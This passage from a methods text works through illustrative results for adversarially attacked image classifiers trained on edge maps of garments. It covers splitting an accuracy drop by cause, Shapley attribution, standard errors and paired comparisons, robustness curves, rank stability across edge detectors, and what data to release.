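| Photographs | Edge maps | 45 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
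| Edge maps | Edge maps | 88 | 42 | 83 | 72 |
| Rounded photographs | Rounded photographs | 84 | 35 | 80 | 60 |

After adversarial training, the photograph network keeps 70/86, or 81%, of its correct answers under attack, and the edge network keeps 72/83, or 87%, which agrees with the claim. The last row tests whether the advantage comes from having only black and white pixels. Networks trained on photographs rounded to black and white keep only 75%, so black and white pixels alone do not produce the advantage.

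The researcher has to run the attacks rather than estimate their effect from the other columns. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on many kinds of shifted images rises linearly with ordinary accuracy. It points out that ℓ∞ robustness does not, because ordinary networks usually have almost none, however accurate they are.

A model's robust accuracy on unfamiliar images may be predictable from its robust accuracy on familiar ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *OODRobustBench* that the two were almost linearly related across 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If accuracy on attacked edge maps followed a similar relationship for networks trained on photographs, the second row would add little information to the first.

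### Splitting a fall in accuracy

The network adversarially trained on photographs scores 86% on photographs without an attack and 40% on edge maps with one. The table allows the researcher to split this fall of 46 points:

lost information: 86 − 83 = 3

distribution shift: 83 − 60 = 23

attack: 60 − 40 = 20

"Lost information" here means the loss that remains after retraining, which could also reflect a network poorly suited to edge maps.

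The parts always add up to 46 because each step starts where the previous one ended, but their sizes depend on the order. If the attack comes first, it accounts for 86 − 70 = 16 points, lost information for 70 − 72 = −2, and distribution shift for 72 − 40 = 32. Information loss cannot really be negative. The −2 arises because edge detection lowers this method's accuracy without an attack but raises it slightly under one. The order would not matter only if the attack lowered accuracy by the same number of points in each of the first three rows, and here the drops are 16, 20 and 11.

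*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in financial forecasting and recommends the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Only three orders make sense here, because unfamiliarity with edge maps cannot have an effect before there are edge maps. Averaging over those three gives 1.3 points for lost information, 29.0 for distribution shift and 15.7 for the attack. These averages don't show that the causes interact, so the researcher should publish the whole table as well.

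Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to explain why a model's performance changed between two environments. They have data only from those two environments, so they must reweight it to estimate the cases where only some of the changes are present, and they need to know which variables cause which. The maker of a benchmark introduces every change deliberately and can test those cases directly. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added change, so ten changes give 1,024.

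Even at a single step, the fall in accuracy can hide many changes in individual predictions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the fall as the share of images the network newly gets wrong (harmful flips) minus the share it newly gets right (corrections). A fall of 3 points could mean 3% harmful flips and no corrections among the garments, or 11% harmful flips and 8% corrections. An attack should produce no corrections, because the attacker can leave an image alone if the network already gets it wrong.

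### How many test images are enough?

If a network classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.6 with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors on each side, or roughly ±1 point with 10,000 images and ±3 with 1,000. Testers often use fewer images to save time on slow attacks. Dong and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 for ImageNet.

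Five edge maps of each of 10,000 garments, made with different thresholds, are not 50,000 independent images. If a network gets all five versions of a garment right or all five wrong, the standard error is still 0.5 points, whereas the formula with n = 50,000 would give 0.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from whole groups of related items. This made the standard error three times as large on one reading test with several questions per passage.

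When two networks are tested on the same images, the comparison should be paired, meaning that it uses the difference between them on each image. Suppose network A classifies 52% of 1,000 attacked garments correctly and network B 50%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of

√( 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 ) ≈ 2.2 points,

so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. But both networks may have been right on the same 46% of garments, with only A right on another 6% and only B right on another 4%. The garments on which they agree do not affect the difference, and the paired standard error is

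√( (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000 ) ≈ 1.0 point.

The same 2 points are now just significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing helps because networks tend to misclassify the same images. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), pairs of ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. For two models with 75% accuracy, this means that only one is right on 12.5% of images instead of 37.5%, which cuts the variance of the comparison to a third. The benefit may be smaller under attack, because the attacker alters each garment image differently for each network.

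It also helps to calculate in advance how small a difference the test can detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. If two networks disagree on 10% of the garments, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 7,800 images, which is most of the test set.

These calculations apply to two particular networks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether two observed scores differ from whether the underlying methods differ when the experiment is repeated. If accuracy typically varies by 1 point between starting weights and each method is averaged over five networks, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points from this variation alone, and more test images would not reduce it.

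### Comparing datasets with different clean accuracies

Without an attack, the edge network classifies 83% of garments correctly and the photograph network 86%, so their accuracies under attack are not directly comparable. Comparing the share of correct answers each network keeps under attack adjusts for this, but the garments the edge network classifies correctly might be easier ones. The researcher can check this by counting only garments that both networks classify correctly without an attack. If there are 7,600 of these, and the edge network keeps 89% of them and the photograph network 86%, the edge network's advantage in the share kept shrinks from about 5 points to 3.

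Ding and colleagues also report the share of all images on which the attack fails to change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. For CIFAR-10 at saturation level 16, this share was 98.4%, while robust accuracy was 79.4%. The measure should be reported with clean accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label scores 100%.

The result can also depend on the budget. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting results over a range of budgets instead of reporting a single one. The illustrative scores for the two adversarially trained networks are:

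| ε × 255 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 74 | 70 |
| Edge maps | 83 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 |

Kunhardt and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area under it, divided by the area it would have if the attack did nothing:

R = 1 / ( f(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀) ) × ∫ f(ε) dε, taken from ε₀ to ε₁,

where f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε. R is 1 if accuracy never falls and close to 0 if it collapses at once. They estimate the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. For the photographs, this gives

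5 × (86/2 + 84 + 81 + 78 + 74 + 70/2) = 1,975,

and dividing by 86 × 25 = 2,150 gives R = 0.92. The edge maps have R = 0.93.

The two networks have nearly equal values of R, but which one is more accurate depends on the budget. The photograph network is more accurate at budgets up to 15/255, and the edge network is more accurate at 25/255, where the shares kept are 81% and 87%. This difference is less visible in R because the average includes small budgets, at which neither network loses much. R also depends on where the interval ends, so the researcher should choose the end point in advance.

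R can also mislead by giving a perfect score of 1 to a network that recognises only 20% of images, if it still classifies all of those correctly however strong the attack. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that comparing R across datasets assumes they have the same chance level. They used only a one-step attack and do not intend R as a guarantee of robustness.

The curve should extend beyond the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST changed slope at about the training budget, possibly because training had moved the decision boundary just beyond it. In this design, the researcher could extend the curve to about 45/255, just below the limit set by the closest pair of garments. Dong and colleagues recommend also plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. If accuracy is still falling at the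 last point, the attack needs more steps.

### Do the rankings survive another detector?

Borji expected more accurate, learned edge detectors to improve the defence further. But when Sun and colleagues later ran tests on Fashion-MNIST, the system with a learned detector did far worse under attack than the one with Canny. So a result from one detector may not hold for edges in general.

The researcher repeats the experiment with thresholds 25% higher, then with graded Sobel maps, retraining every network and adapting the attack each time. The table gives illustrative robust accuracies in percent.

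| Training method | Canny, chosen thresholds | Canny, higher thresholds | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 72 | 65 | 60 |
| Method B | 70 | 66 | 69 |
| Method C | 67 | 61 | 66 |
| Method D | 63 | 58 | 70 |
| Method E | 56 | 50 | 54 |
| Ordinary training | 42 | 40 | 3 |

Spearman's formula for the rank correlation between two columns is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where n is the number of methods and d is the number of places a method moves. With higher thresholds, adversarial training and method B swap places. The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The two methods are also only a point apart, which may be no more than the variation between starting weights. With Sobel maps, adversarial training falls from first to fourth and method D rises from fourth to first. The sum is then 18 and ρ is 0.49. With six methods, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant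 at the 5% level.

Including an obviously weak method makes rankings look more stable than they are. Ordinary training comes last with every detector, and removing it lowers the correlation between the rankings from the chosen Canny setting and Sobel from 0.49 to 0.10. The same thing happens with real results from Risse and colleagues, who tested five training methods on CIFAR-10. As the budget rose from 1/255 to 8/255, adversarial training fell from first to fourth, and Wong and Kolter's method rose from third to first. Removing ordinary training changes the correlation between those two rankings from 0.3 to −0.4.

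### What to release

The researcher should publish the edge maps as image files, since another version of the software may draw them differently. The researcher should also publish the code, because an attacker changes the photograph and the detector then has to run again. Before release, the researcher runs the code on all 70,000 photographs and confirms that every pixel matches the image files.

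*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each test item, the test conditions, and every model's response and score. For this benchmark, they would publish the altered photographs and each network's answer for each garment before and after every attack.

Combining attacks requires results for each garment, because total scores don't show which garments survived which attack. If 74% of garments survive one attack and 75% survive another, the share that survives both could be anywhere from 49% to 74%. With results for each garment, anyone who later finds a stronger attack can combine it with the published ones without rerunning them.

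### Which results would support the claim?

For the first part of the claim to hold, the edge networks must still classify a larger share of the garments that both kinds of network recognise correctly under attack than the photograph networks do, and the gap must exceed the variation across test images and starting weights. The advantage must also persist with more attack steps and a different edge detector, and networks trained on rounded photographs must not show it. For the second part to hold, the ranking of training methods must stay much the same across detectors, except among methods whose scores are too close to separate.

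The invented results support only a narrower claim, that adversarially trained networks keep a larger share of their correct answers with Canny edges at the chosen thresholds and a budget of 25/255. Suppose the adversarially trained Sobel network has a clean accuracy of 85%. It then keeps 60/85, or 71%, of its correct answers, less than the photograph network's 81%. Sobel maps also remove most of the shading, so removing shading alone cannot explain the advantage of the Canny maps. That advantage may depend on the Canny detector's thresholds or its thin lines. The ranking of training methods would hold for Canny with similar thresholds, but not for edges in general.

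Other results would change the claim. If the networks trained on rounded photographs had also kept 87%, the researcher could attribute the advantage only to the two-valued pixels. If the advantage appeared only with adversarial training, the researcher would have to limit the claim to that method. If it disappeared when the attack ran for more steps, the original attack was too weak, and the researcher would have no evidence that edges help.
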